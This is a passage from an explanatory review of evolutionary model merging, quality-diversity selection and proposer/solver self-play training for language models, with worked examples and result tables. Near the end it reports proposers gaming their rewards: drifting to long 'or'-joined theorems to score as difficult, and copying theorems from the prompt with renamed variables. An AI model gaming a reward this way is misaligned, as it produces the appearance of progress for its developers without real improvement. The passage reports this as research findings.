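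Akiba and colleagues combined both remedies and let an evolutionary algorithm choose the settings separately for each layer. The algorithm, CMA-ES, proposes batches of settings and shifts later proposals towards those that scored best. They used it to combine a Japanese language model with other models that had mathematical ability. The combined model had seven billion weights and scored higher on Japanese benchmarks than some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion weights. Separate settings for each layer also give the search many more than two numbers to vary, so it isn't confined to a plane.

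They also evolved the route a signal takes through the layers, which can cross from one model to another. This method leaves the weights unchanged and doesn't require a common base model, but the number of possible routes makes the search difficult. Two 32-layer models and a route of 60 steps allow 65⁶⁰ routes, a number with 109 digits. To make the search manageable, Akiba and colleagues laid the layers out in order, repeated the sequence a few times, and let evolution decide only which layers to include.

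CycleQD grows a population of models instead of searching for one recipe. It keeps an archive for each of three skills. Each archive is a grid whose axes are scores on the other two skills, and each cell holds only the model that is best at the archive's own skill among those found with that combination of scores. CycleQD switches archives every generation, so coding is the score to improve in one generation and an axis of the grid in the next. After 1,200 generations, it merges the best model from each archive into one.

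That final model averaged 52.4 across the three skills, compared with 45.6 for the best expert and 47.0 for a model fine-tuned on all the data together. Kuroki and colleagues credit mutation with much of CycleQD's advantage over other merging methods, but one result counts against this. NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, reached 51.6 by searching only for the best coefficients for mixing the experts' task vectors. Mutation, the archives and the rotation together added only 0.8 points to that.

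M2N2, the method of Abrantes and colleagues, can produce models outside the plane without mutation. It puts all the weights in a fixed order, picks a random split point, and mixes the parents in one ratio before the split and the reverse ratio after it. For example, parent A's share of the mixture might be three quarters before the split and one quarter after it. When the resulting child is merged with another model, a split at a different point can create three stretches with different mixtures, and later merges can add more. Dai and colleagues suggest that AC/DC could adopt this more flexible kind of merging.

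AC/DC picks parents at random, whereas M2N2 picks the first parent by its score and then favours a second that does well on the questions the first gets wrong. Models that answer the same question correctly share the credit, so if four models do, each gets a quarter of a point.

Abrantes and colleagues used M2N2 to combine a mathematics specialist with an agent trained to shop on simulated websites. Each method had 1,000 evaluations, and its scores are averages over three runs:

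| Model or method | School mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics seed | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| Shopping seed | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.34 | 87.95 | 61.15 |
| CMA-ES, one ratio per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |

M2N2's best combined model kept nearly all the shopping ability but lost almost half the mathematics score. The split points raised the average score by only 2.3 points. Without them, every descendant of two seeds can be described by a single number, its position on the arc along which M2N2 mixes the seeds. Adjusting that number alone could produce most of the improvement over the seeds.

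The low score for CMA-ES is harder to interpret. Abrantes and colleagues think that dividing the model into fixed layers was probably to blame, but good mixtures were available even with those layers. Setting all 32 ratios to the same value would produce almost the same models as M2N2 without split points, and those scored 61.15. CMA-ES failed to find mixtures that good in 1,000 evaluations. Having more ratios to adjust also means a larger space to search.

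Dai and colleagues place GENOME, which Yiqun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, in the same line of research. GENOME evolves a population of language models towards higher benchmark scores.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues described in 2025, evolves an agent's code, the program around a language model that controls which tools it uses and how it approaches a task. The code can be changed in any way that someone could write, so the search isn't limited to mixtures of the starting agents and doesn't require matching weights. However, the underlying model never improves because its weights stay fixed.

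Dai and colleagues do see one similarity, which is that weak individuals in both systems can be stepping stones to good ones. One member of a Qwen2 task force, created in generation 17, descended from a model created in generation 14. The earlier model scored 0.476 on the tasks, lower than both of its parents, which scored 0.528 and 0.488.

### When merging fails

Averaging two models makes sense only if corresponding weights play the same role in both. In the toy network, suppose one parent has u = 1 and v = 1, and the other has u = −1 and v = −1. Both turn an input of 1 into 1, because two negatives multiply to a positive. Although the parents behave identically, their average has u = 0 and v = 0, so it outputs 0.

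This is why AC/DC needs seeds with a common base model. Models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same internal arrangement, and light training usually leaves most of it in place. Abrantes and colleagues note that even models with a shared base become impractical to merge when fine-tuning has taken them far from it. They suspect that the models then represent information in incompatible ways. They also suggest that models evolving together should stay compatible, because a model that can no longer merge can't produce working offspring. Nobody has tested this idea directly.

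Dai and colleagues looked for a measurement that would identify good seeds before a run. They first tried how far each seed had moved from its base model, but this didn't predict the outcome. The Llama 3 seeds had moved by very similar amounts but merged badly. They then measured the distance between each pair of seeds and divided the shortest distance by the longest. For three seeds, distances of 1, 10 and 10 give a ratio of 0.1, which means two seeds are much closer to each other than to the third. Distances of 8, 9 and 10 give a ratio of 0.8, which means the seeds are roughly equally far apart.

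| Seeds | Shortest distance ÷ longest | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.047 | good |
| Qwen2.5, as used in the main runs | 0.097 | good |
| DeepSeek | 0.642 | best of the five |
| Llama 3 | 0.786 | poor |
| Qwen2.5, the official experts | 0.834 | poor |

The two Qwen2.5 rows are the most informative because they share a base model. Alibaba's own general, mathematics and coding models merged badly, while a set that included specialists from other developers merged well. This suggests that the choice of fine-tuned models mattered as well as their family.

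Dai and colleagues report that the ratio predicted four of the five outcomes. The exception was DeepSeek, which merged best without having a close pair. But they found the pattern in these same five cases, so it has not been tested on new ones. A cut-off of 0.7 would sort all five correctly, but it would be equally untested. They urge caution and suggest that the identity of the closest seeds may also matter. In DeepSeek, the closest seeds were the mathematics and coding specialists, which were the furthest apart in the official Qwen2.5 set.

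A ratio may also be low because two of the three seeds are nearly the same model, which makes the triangle a thin sliver. Merging those two changes very little, so little can go wrong. The ratio might then identify seeds that are safe to merge without showing whether merging them would bring much benefit.

Kuroki and colleagues found a related pattern in models that outline objects in images. They merged six pairs of specialists, drawn from four models, and compared each merged model's scores with those of its specialists. Pairs whose task vectors had more similar singular values merged better, with a correlation of 0.83. The specialists for polyps and skin lesions had a similarity of 0.99, and their merged model kept 96% of their performance on average. The pair for polyps and leaves had a similarity of 0.93 and kept 62%. This sample is also small, but both studies suggest that the relation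 between the specialists is worth checking.

CycleQD's results also show that Llama 3 models can be merged successfully. Kuroki and colleagues trained their three experts from the same instruction-tuned model with similar settings. Dai and colleagues instead used public Llama 3 models from three different developers, and the resulting task forces did worse than asking the general model repeatedly. Developers who plan to merge models may therefore get better results by training their own specialists for merging than by collecting existing ones.

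The most practical way to test existing models is to start a run and count the models that produce gibberish in the first few generations. During development, Dai and colleagues found that runs with many of these early failures reliably ended with poor results. The Llama 3 run produced far more gibberish models than the Qwen2 run.

### What a run costs

The 324 GPU hours for an AC/DC run include merging and testing the models, running the scientist model, and comparing tasks for similarity. That is about four GPU hours for each of the 80 or so models that the run saves, or about 49 minutes for each of the 400 children.

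Testing accounts for much of the work in systems like this. AC/DC's 400 children may each be tested on up to 250 active tasks, or as many as 100,000 attempts in total, before the program re-tests any models on a revised pool. CycleQD took about 410 GPU hours, compared with about 200 for ordinary fine-tuning. Kuroki and colleagues attribute most of the difference to testing the models on agent tasks. They did the merging on CPUs. In the M2N2 experiment, each method used four GPUs for about a day, or 96 GPU hours.

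Dai and colleagues compare their four hours per model with reinforcement learning (training on a reward), which they estimate takes between 100 and 100,000 GPU hours for a model with seven billion weights. The comparison makes merging look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the compute other people had already used to train the seeds. The savings are most useful to someone who already has compatible specialists and wants many variants of them, since anyone without a specialist still has to train one.

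## How a run decides which models to keep

Each generation of an AC/DC run produces up to 24 candidate models for 16 places. AC/DC chooses among them using quality-diversity, a family of evolutionary methods that search for a collection of solutions that are both good and different from one another, unlike novelty search, which rewards only difference. Keeping the 16 highest scorers would probably make the models more alike over time, because closely related models tend to solve the same tasks.

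### MAP-Elites and its fixed grid

The standard quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it using robot design as an example. The user chooses a measure of quality, such as speed, and some features worth varying, such as height and weight. The program divides each feature into bands, which together form a grid, and keeps the fastest robot it has found for each cell. Three bands of height and three of weight make nine cells, so a run could end with nine robots, including the fastest tall, light one and the fastest short, heavy one.

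The program picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the robot in it, and measures the result. The new robot goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A slow robot therefore survives as long as no faster robot falls in its cell, and its descendants may be the fastest in a very different cell. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together found better solutions for each cell than searching them separately.

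The user must fix the grid before the run starts. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires knowing the range of each feature, and that some cells may stay empty because no solution could fit them. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of features.

These limits matter a great deal for AC/DC. If each of its 250 active tasks were a feature with two values, solved or failed, the grid would have 2²⁵⁰ cells, a number with 76 digits. Almost every model would have a cell to itself and so would compete with no other model. The features would also change whenever the tasks did.

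CycleQD, Kuroki and colleagues' system, avoids this by using overall scores on a few skills as axes. Dai and colleagues object that such scores hide differences between models. If one model answers 40% of a set of science questions because it knows physics, and another answers 40% because it knows biology, both fall in the same band for science, and the program may discard one of them.

### Skill vectors and Coverage

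AC/DC describes each model by a skill vector, a list of ones and zeros that records which tasks it solved. Here are three models and six tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The share of ones in a model's vector is its fitness, and their positions show which tasks the model is good at. Nobody has to decide in advance which kinds of specialist to look for. When the tasks change, the vector's entries change with them, and there is no grid to rebuild. The only requirement is that all vectors cover the same tasks in the same order, so the models are re-tested after each revision of the task pool.

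Skill vectors also make it easy to calculate what a group of models can do together. Coverage is the share of questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly. For Q questions,

Coverage = (1/Q) Σ c_q, summed over q = 1 to Q,

where c_q is 1 if at least one of the models answers question q correctly, and 0 if they all fail.

In the table, A and B together have a Coverage of 4/6, the same as A alone, while A and C together have 6/6. So C is the best partner for A, even though it is the weakest of the three models. Coverage gives the group full credit even if nobody could tell which answer was right, so it is an upper limit on what a user would get in practice.

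### Dominated novelty search

AC/DC chooses which models to keep with a version of dominated novelty search. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe the idea as eliminating a solution if it is both worse than an existing one and similar to it. A solution can survive by being better than the others or by being different from the ones that beat it.

For each model, AC/DC's program does the following:

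1. It finds all the models with higher fitness.
2. For each of these fitter models, it counts the tasks that the model being scored solves and the fitter one fails, and expresses the count as a percentage of all tasks.
3. It averages the three lowest percentages, or all of them if there are fewer than three.

A model with no fitter rival gets a score of 999, which puts it ahead of everything else.

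In the example, no model is fitter than A, so A gets 999. Only A is fitter than B, and A solves every task that B solves, so B scores 0. Both A and B are fitter than C, but both fail the two tasks that C solves, so C gets 2/6, or 33.3%, against each of them and averages 33.3. With only two places, the program would keep A and C. Selection by fitness alone would keep A and B, and the group would lose the ability to solve tasks 5 and 6.

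The full rule also gives more weight to difficult tasks. The weight wᵢ of task i is the share of the current models that fail it, and step 2 becomes

100 × (sum of wᵢ over the tasks that this model solves and the fitter one fails) ÷ (sum of wᵢ over all tasks).

Tasks 1 to 3 each have a weight of 1/3 because one of the three models fails each task. Tasks 4 to 6 each have a weight of 2/3 because two models fail each task. The six weights add up to 3, and the two tasks that C solves have a combined weight of 4/3, so C's score rises from 33.3 to 44.4. B's score stays at 0. Dai and colleagues note that this weighting resembles the shared credit in M2N2, the method of Abrantes and colleagues.

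AC/DC changes how the original method measures difference. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use ordinary distance, which is the same in both directions. That makes sense for robots that end up in different places, since one place need not be better than another. With skill vectors, ordinary distance would give high scores to models that fail. A model that solved nothing would differ from A on four tasks, from B on three and from C on two, an average of three. B differs from A, the only model fitter than B, on just one task. Ordinary distance would therefore rank the model that solved nothing above B. AC/DC counts only the tasks a model adds, so both score 0.

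The score is still only a rough guide to what a model adds to the group. Imagine a fourth model, D, that solves only task 5. Without weights, it gets 16.7% against A, 16.7% against B and 0% against C, for an average of 11.1. D would rank above B, even though it adds nothing to Coverage because C already solves task 5. Exact duplicates are also a problem, because they have the same fitness and so neither counts as a fitter rival to the other. If a second model solved the same two tasks as C, both would score 33.3.

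Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the original method on simulated robots, with ten runs for each comparison. It did significantly better than MAP-Elites with a two-legged walker and with a four-legged robot among obstacles, where the grid included cells that no robot could reach. The two methods did about equally well with the four-legged robot on open ground, where the grid suited the problem. This supports the case against fixed grids, but the experiments did not involve language models or changing tasks.

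In a small comparison, Dai and colleagues evolved language models on 200 fixed tasks, once with dominated novelty search and once with CycleQD. The best five models from dominated novelty search together solved 60.5% of the tasks, compared with 56.5% for five from CycleQD.

### Removing incoherent models

Before calculating these scores, the program gives each new model three randomly chosen tasks and removes the model if the judge model classes its answers as gibberish. Under the judge's instructions, gibberish includes jumbled words, strings of symbols, endless repetition, empty answers and answers that ignore the task, but answers do not have to be correct.

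Broken models need to be filtered out even though they would usually have low fitness, because a low-fitness model can survive dominated novelty search by solving a few tasks that fitter models fail, and it may do so by luck. For example, the correct answer to AC/DC's seed question about the fallen tree is option C, and the marking function checks only for that letter. A broken model that answered "C" to everything would pass, and if the fitter models got the question wrong, it would appear to have a rare legal skill.

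Three answers are a small sample. If a model breaks down on half of all tasks, there is a 12.5% chance that none of the three answers will show it. If it breaks down on one task in ten, the chance is about 73%. The filter can therefore catch badly damaged models but will miss many that fail only occasionally.

It may also remove some useful variety, because the judge is instructed to consider whether an answer's format is highly unexpected. One model in a finished task force wrote an analogy as a Python function. Dai and colleagues present this as a sign of diversity, but a stricter judge might have rejected the answer.

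### Choosing the task force

The program chooses the task force from the historical archive, picking the models with the highest combined Coverage on all the accepted tasks. It uses the archive because the 16 models active at the end of a run are not necessarily the best group. A specialist may have lost its place in generation 20, for example, because the tasks it was good at had left the active pool.

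Dai and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways of choosing from the same archives. The figures are Coverage on seven benchmarks, averaged over four families of models:

| How the task force was chosen | 3 models | 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Coverage on the evolved tasks | 60.47 | 68.24 |
| Highest individual fitness | 59.94 | 67.44 |
| At random | 57.38 | 65.74 |

Choosing by Coverage beat a random choice by 2.5 points with eight models and by 3.1 points with three, so the evolved tasks are somewhat useful for predicting which models will do well on benchmarks not used in the choice. Most of the gain came from picking strong models. With eight models, choosing by fitness beat a random choice by 1.7 points, and looking for complementary skills added only 0.8. The random groups also did fairly well, probably because every model in the archive had already passed at least one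 round of selection.

For the Qwen2 task force, this method picked eight models with fitness ranging from 0.53 to 0.62. The fittest was a merged model from generation 30. The group also included one model that the run had not created, the general instruction-tuned model that had served as one of the three seeds.

### Removing the parts one at a time

To find out which parts of AC/DC matter, Dai and colleagues ran versions that each lacked one part and a version that lacked four. The fitness-only version keeps the models that solve the most tasks, regardless of how they differ. The novelty filter checks that a new task differs enough from earlier ones.

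| Version | Coverage, 3 models | Coverage, 8 models | Change with 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.82 | 69.00 | – |
| Fitness only | 58.36 | 67.82 | −1.18 |
| No mutation | 59.66 | 67.81 | −1.19 |
| No novelty filter for tasks | 60.32 | 68.63 | −0.37 |
| No incoherence filter | 58.43 | 68.12 | −0.88 |
| All four changes together | 58.46 | 61.98 | −7.02 |

These results are for Qwen2 models only, and the averages leave out Minerva, a mathematics benchmark.

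With eight models, the losses from removing each of the four parts separately add up to 3.6 points, about half the loss from removing all four together. The parts may compensate for one another. Without dominated novelty search, for example, mutation and a varied supply of tasks could still keep the models from becoming too similar. The gain from adding more models fits this explanation. Going from three models to eight raised Coverage by 8 to 10 points in the full system and in each version with one part missing. It added only 3.5 points in the version with all four missing, which suggests that the extra models mostly solved the same questions as the first three.

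The results for three models don't follow the same pattern. Removing all four parts lowered the result by 2.4 points, about as much as removing only the incoherence filter or using fitness alone. If each part makes its own contribution, removing all four should do more harm than either of those changes. A small task force may need only a few good models, which even the simplest version can find, or the similar drops may be due to chance.

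Dai and colleagues report that most of these losses are statistically significant. But their test repeatedly resamples the differences on the seven benchmarks, so it shows whether a loss was consistent across benchmarks, not whether a second run would give the same result. They ran the full system twice on Qwen2.5, and with eight models the two runs differed by about 1.3 points on the median benchmark. An average over seven benchmarks should vary less than that, unless one run produces better models overall. Even so, losses of 0.4 to 1.2 points are too small to rank the individual parts with confidence. The 7-point loss is much harder to explain by chance, and the full system did better than the stripped-down version on all seven benchmarks.

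## Training a task proposer and a solver against each other

AC/DC uses its tasks only to choose among merged models, while the main alternative is to train a model on the tasks. A proposer invents tasks, a solver attempts them, and reinforcement learning trains both. A single language model often plays both roles, and there is usually no population of models. PAIRED trained a maze-builder against maze-solvers in a similar way, but its builder could only place walls, a start and a goal. A language model can propose any task it can write down, which makes it harder to ensure that the tasks are correct and worth learning from.

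### One round of training

A typical round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks.
2. The solver attempts each task several times, and the program calculates the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed.
3. The program rewards the proposer for tasks of a suitable difficulty and updates its weights.
4. The program trains the solver on the tasks, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

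Later systems followed two designs from 2025. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model as both proposer and solver and updated it for both roles at every step. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made two copies of a base model, one for each role, and trained them in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learned.

R-Zero and several later systems update the weights by group relative policy optimisation, which compares each answer with the others to the same question. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When all eight get the same reward, every answer scores 0 and the solver learns nothing from them, so the proposer has to keep finding tasks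 that the solver gets right only some of the time.

### Two rewards for difficulty

Absolute Zero bases the proposer's reward on the solve rate s:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

R-Zero uses

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

and subtracts a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. Here p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer, which stands in for the solve rate. Without the penalty, the two rules give these rewards:

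| Successes in 8 attempts | Rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 1 − 0.875 = 0.125 | 1 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25 |

When the solver makes eight attempts at each task, Absolute Zero's formula gives the proposer the highest average reward for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. One success in eight earns the most, 0.875, but the solver often fails all eight attempts at a nearly impossible task, and the proposer then earns nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is q, the average reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, which is highest when q is about 0.26 and falls to 0.13 when q is 0.02. More attempts would move the target towards harder tasks.

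Huang and colleagues justify their 50% target with an earlier result on learning efficiency. The result gives a lower limit on how far the solver is from the best possible solver. This limit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, so it is largest when p is one half.

Neither formula depends on what a task is about. The proposer gets the same reward for a geometry problem and a tedious sum if the solver gets both right half the time. Some systems add another preference. In *Agent0* (2025), for example, the proposer earns more for tasks on which the solver is uncertain and often uses a tool. This reward still doesn't measure whether the solver learned anything useful.

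### Where the correct answers come from

Absolute Zero gets its answers by running code. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, the input is 1, 2, 3, and the output is 12. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 12, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. Absolute Zero uses Python to check that the proposer's program runs and then to check the solver's answer.

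R-Zero uses a majority vote to decide which answer to treat as correct. After each update, the proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the question's label, and R-Zero keeps the question if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.

This method works without a checker, but the most common answer can be wrong. Suppose the right answer is 18, and the solver answers 12 five times, 18 three times and something else twice. Agreement is exactly 50%, so the proposer earns the full reward, the question passes the filter, and training pushes the solver towards 12.

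In SPICE, a 2025 system, the proposer writes questions from a collection of documents, and the program takes each answer from the source text. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with SPICE. The proposer's reward in SPICE peaks at a 50% solve rate, as it does in R-Zero, but falls off more gently. At a 25% solve rate, the reward is about 0.82 in SPICE and 0.5 in R-Zero.

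In mathematics, a proof checker can judge the solver's answers. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The proposer writes only the statement of a theorem, and any proof that Lean accepts counts as correct. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses commercial optimisation software in a similar way. The proposer writes a practical problem in words together with its equations, the software finds the best possible value, and the solver has to reach that value from the words alone. If the words don't match the equations, though, the check may reject a correct answer to the problem as worded.

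Requiring reliable checks limits the variety of tasks. A Python interpreter can't grade an essay, for example, and Huang and colleagues say that creative writing and dialogue remain difficult for R-Zero because these tasks lack clear standards of correctness.

### How much the proposer's training adds

Both early systems produced large gains without any training questions written by people. Absolute Zero raised the average scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The 7-billion-weight model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it trained only on code. R-Zero raised the average score of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, with most of the gain in the first.

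Part of these gains may come from the solver's practice alone, whether or not the proposer is trained. Huang and colleagues tested this by training solvers on questions from an untrained proposer. With the eight-billion-weight model, the average score rose from 48.6 to 52.1, and training the proposer as well raised it to 53.7, so roughly two thirds of the gain needed no coevolution. With the four-billion-weight model, most of the gain came from training the proposer. The average was 45.0 with the untrained proposer and 49.9 with the trained one, which is slightly higher than the final score in the paper's round-by-round results.

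*CompassPlay* (2026) repeated Absolute Zero and found less benefit from the proposer's difficulty reward. Each run trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 200 steps. Rewarding only the solver's answers raised accuracy from 46.6% to 55.0% in coding and from 40.5% to 48.0% in mathematics. Adding the proposer's reward gave 56.9% in coding, a small improvement, and 47.7% in mathematics, no clear difference. The solver-only result comes from a single run, and because both roles shared one set of weights, the proposer still changed as the solver learned.

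Training the proposer may matter more in long runs. Bailey and colleagues trained a solver for about 200 rounds with a frozen proposer, whose weights stay fixed. The solver did better than one trained without invented tasks, but it gradually learned to solve the tasks the proposer could produce and ran short of useful practice. AC/DC also keeps its scientist model frozen.

### Why the gains stop

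R-Zero's gains reversed within a few rounds at every size in this test:

| Weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |
| Correct labels, 4 billion | – | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

Huang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths mean little. But at every model size there is a clear early jump, with little improvement after it.

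Incorrect labels are an obvious possible cause. As the questions got harder, the majority vote was wrong more often. The percentages in the table come from checking 500 questions with a Gemini model. An earlier check of 200 questions per round with GPT-4o gave different percentages but also showed the vote's accuracy falling, from 79% to 69% and then 63%.

Bad labels can't fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline after a round in which 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's existing biases. Using one model as both proposer and solver made the results worse. Its score peaked at 47.3 in the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, and its labels were less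 accurate in every round.

Yu and colleagues measured the loss of variety by counting the different pairs of neighbouring words in R-Zero's questions. The measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions had become much longer and so contained more different pairs. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares questions only within a batch, so it doesn't penalise a proposer for repeating ideas from earlier batches. The penalty still helps, since removing it lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

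Correct answers do not prevent the decline either. Bailey and colleagues ran a version of their system that rewarded the Lean proposer only for difficulty. The proposer drifted towards theorems with long conclusions joined by "or", such as "the triangle is isosceles, or this angle is acute, or that side is longer". More than 80% of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with under 10% in the original set, and the average conclusion became almost ten times as long. Lean verified the proofs, and the solver had more solvable problems to practise on than before, but it solved fewer of the theorems the researchers cared about.

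Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network. They prove that a proposer moving through this network at random is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially, provided the network is well connected and training affects the prover as they assume. To address the problem of artificially complex theorems, they introduce a measure of diversity and a proposer designed to increase it. The proof shows that endless growth is possible in principle, but real proposers may not explore as evenly as the random walk.

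The solver can also stop a run by becoming too predictable. If it gives the same answer every time it tries a task, nearly every task has a solve rate of 0 or 1, and the proposer gets no reward. Bailey and colleagues saw this form of disengagement with CISPO, a standard training method that compares groups of answers. A simpler rule kept the proofs varied by reinforcing correct proofs only for problems that the solver got right at most half the time.

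Self-play does not always stall early. *MM-Zero* (2026) applied it to models that handle both images and text, and their average score rose from 50.7% at the start to 54.1% in round three and 56.6% in round five. Five rounds is a short run, but R-Zero's models had all passed their peak by the fourth.

### Outside guidance for reasoning models

The proposer usually needs some guidance from outside the loop. R-Few, a system by Yu and colleagues, uses human examples from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 web questions. It puts up to five examples in the proposer's prompt. The solver trains on both human and invented questions, limited to those with solve rates between 30% and 70%. Training runs for ten cycles, each with five proposer steps and ten solver steps. R-Few's questions stayed about the same length and kept their variety, unlike R-Zero's.

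*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagEvo, a system that bases new questions on the solver's mistakes. A separate language model compares an answer that matches the majority with one that doesn't, and looks for the first point at which the reasoning differs. It records the cause, such as forgetting to check when an inequality becomes an equality. The proposer then writes new questions about causes that keep recurring. DiagEvo also drops a question if the two most common answers have similar shares of the vote. In the earlier example, five votes for 12 and three for 18 might be too close, depending on the threshold.

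Both papers report averages for the eight-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on the same nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning:

| Method | Outside material | Yu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | none | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| SPICE | document collection | 55.4 | 53.9 |
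| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 examples | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 examples | 56.7 | – |
| DiagEvo | separate four-billion-weight model | – | 57.4 |
| General-Reasoner, no self-play | 232,000 examples | 56.0 | – |

The two scores for SPICE differ by 1.5 points, so smaller gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Some figures match across the two columns because they were copied from the same earlier results, so they don't confirm each other. Even so, R-Few's lead over R-Zero is consistent with its steadier questions, and it needed only a small share of the human examples. With the four-billion-parameter model, R-Few scored 50.7 using 5% of the examples, while General-Reasoner scored 54.3 using all of them, so a few examples don't always replace the full set.

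DiagEvo receives no outside tasks, but its diagnostician is an instruction-tuned model already trained on a lot of human data. Replacing the diagnostician with a 235-billion-parameter model raised the average only from 57.4 to 58.2, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to require a much stronger teacher, though it may still require an outside one.

### Guidance towards particular theorems and skills

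Bailey and colleagues built a system called Self-Guided Self-Play, which starts with 3,323 Lean theorems. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer writes an easier related problem. A third model, the Guide, scores how relevant and cleanly stated the new problem is. The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, which is 1 − s for solvable problems outside the easiest 30% of the batch.

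The system solved more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning throughout the run, and its eventual ceiling, estimated by fitting a curve to the results, was 7% higher. It solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Asking for problems related to the target theorems mattered most. A proposer given neither target theorems nor a Guide did no better than having no proposer. Removing only the Guide lowered the estimated ceiling from 67.1% to 65.5%. That 1.6-point drop is not much larger than the 1.1 points by which the estimates varied when the researchers left out some of the data.

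After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-weight model from the same family. But the larger model had four attempts at each theorem, while the solver trained on those theorems and had eight attempts at each in every round. The result is good evidence that self-play can keep working on a fixed set of hard problems, but weaker evidence of how the solver would do on new ones. The training also used substantial outside material: the theorem statements, a solver already trained for Lean, and a scoring guide that the researchers revised by hand after reading the proposer's output.

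CompassPlay instead rewards tasks that push the solver's weights in a useful direction. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a loss, the error on a task, changes with each weight. Training on a task moves the weights against its gradient. If g is a proposed task's gradient and h is the gradient for a set of reference problems, a small training step of size η lowers the reference error by approximately η times the inner product of g and h. CompassPlay uses the cosine, which removes the effect of the gradients' lengths:

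r = (g · h) ÷ (‖g‖ ‖h‖).

Suppose a model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (3, 4). A task with the gradient (4, 3) has a cosine of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96 with the reference gradient, so practising it should help with the reference problems. A task with the gradient (4, −3) has a cosine of 0, so practising it should make no immediate difference to those problems. If the solver gets each task right half the time, a difficulty reward would be the same for both.

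In the coding experiments, the reference was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. Compared with Absolute Zero's reward, gradient alignment raised coding accuracy by 1.5 points and mathematics accuracy by 2.7. Each figure averages three runs, and the mathematics results varied so much between runs that the mathematics gain could be due to chance. Calculating gradients also takes time, so when each method had 69 GPU hours, the advantage was smaller, at about one point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

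In the Lean version, the better reward led the proposer to copy. The program used the proof of an already solved theorem as the reference, and the proposer could see that theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-duplicates of the ones in its prompt, often with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of difference in wording reduced copying to below 0.5%. With this change, the system needed 40% fewer GPU hours to solve as many theorems as it had solved with the difficulty reward in 150 iterations. By iteration 150 it had solved 2,031 theorems, only slightly more than the 2,010 solved with the difficulty reward, and each version was run once.

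### Longer tasks and a library of skills

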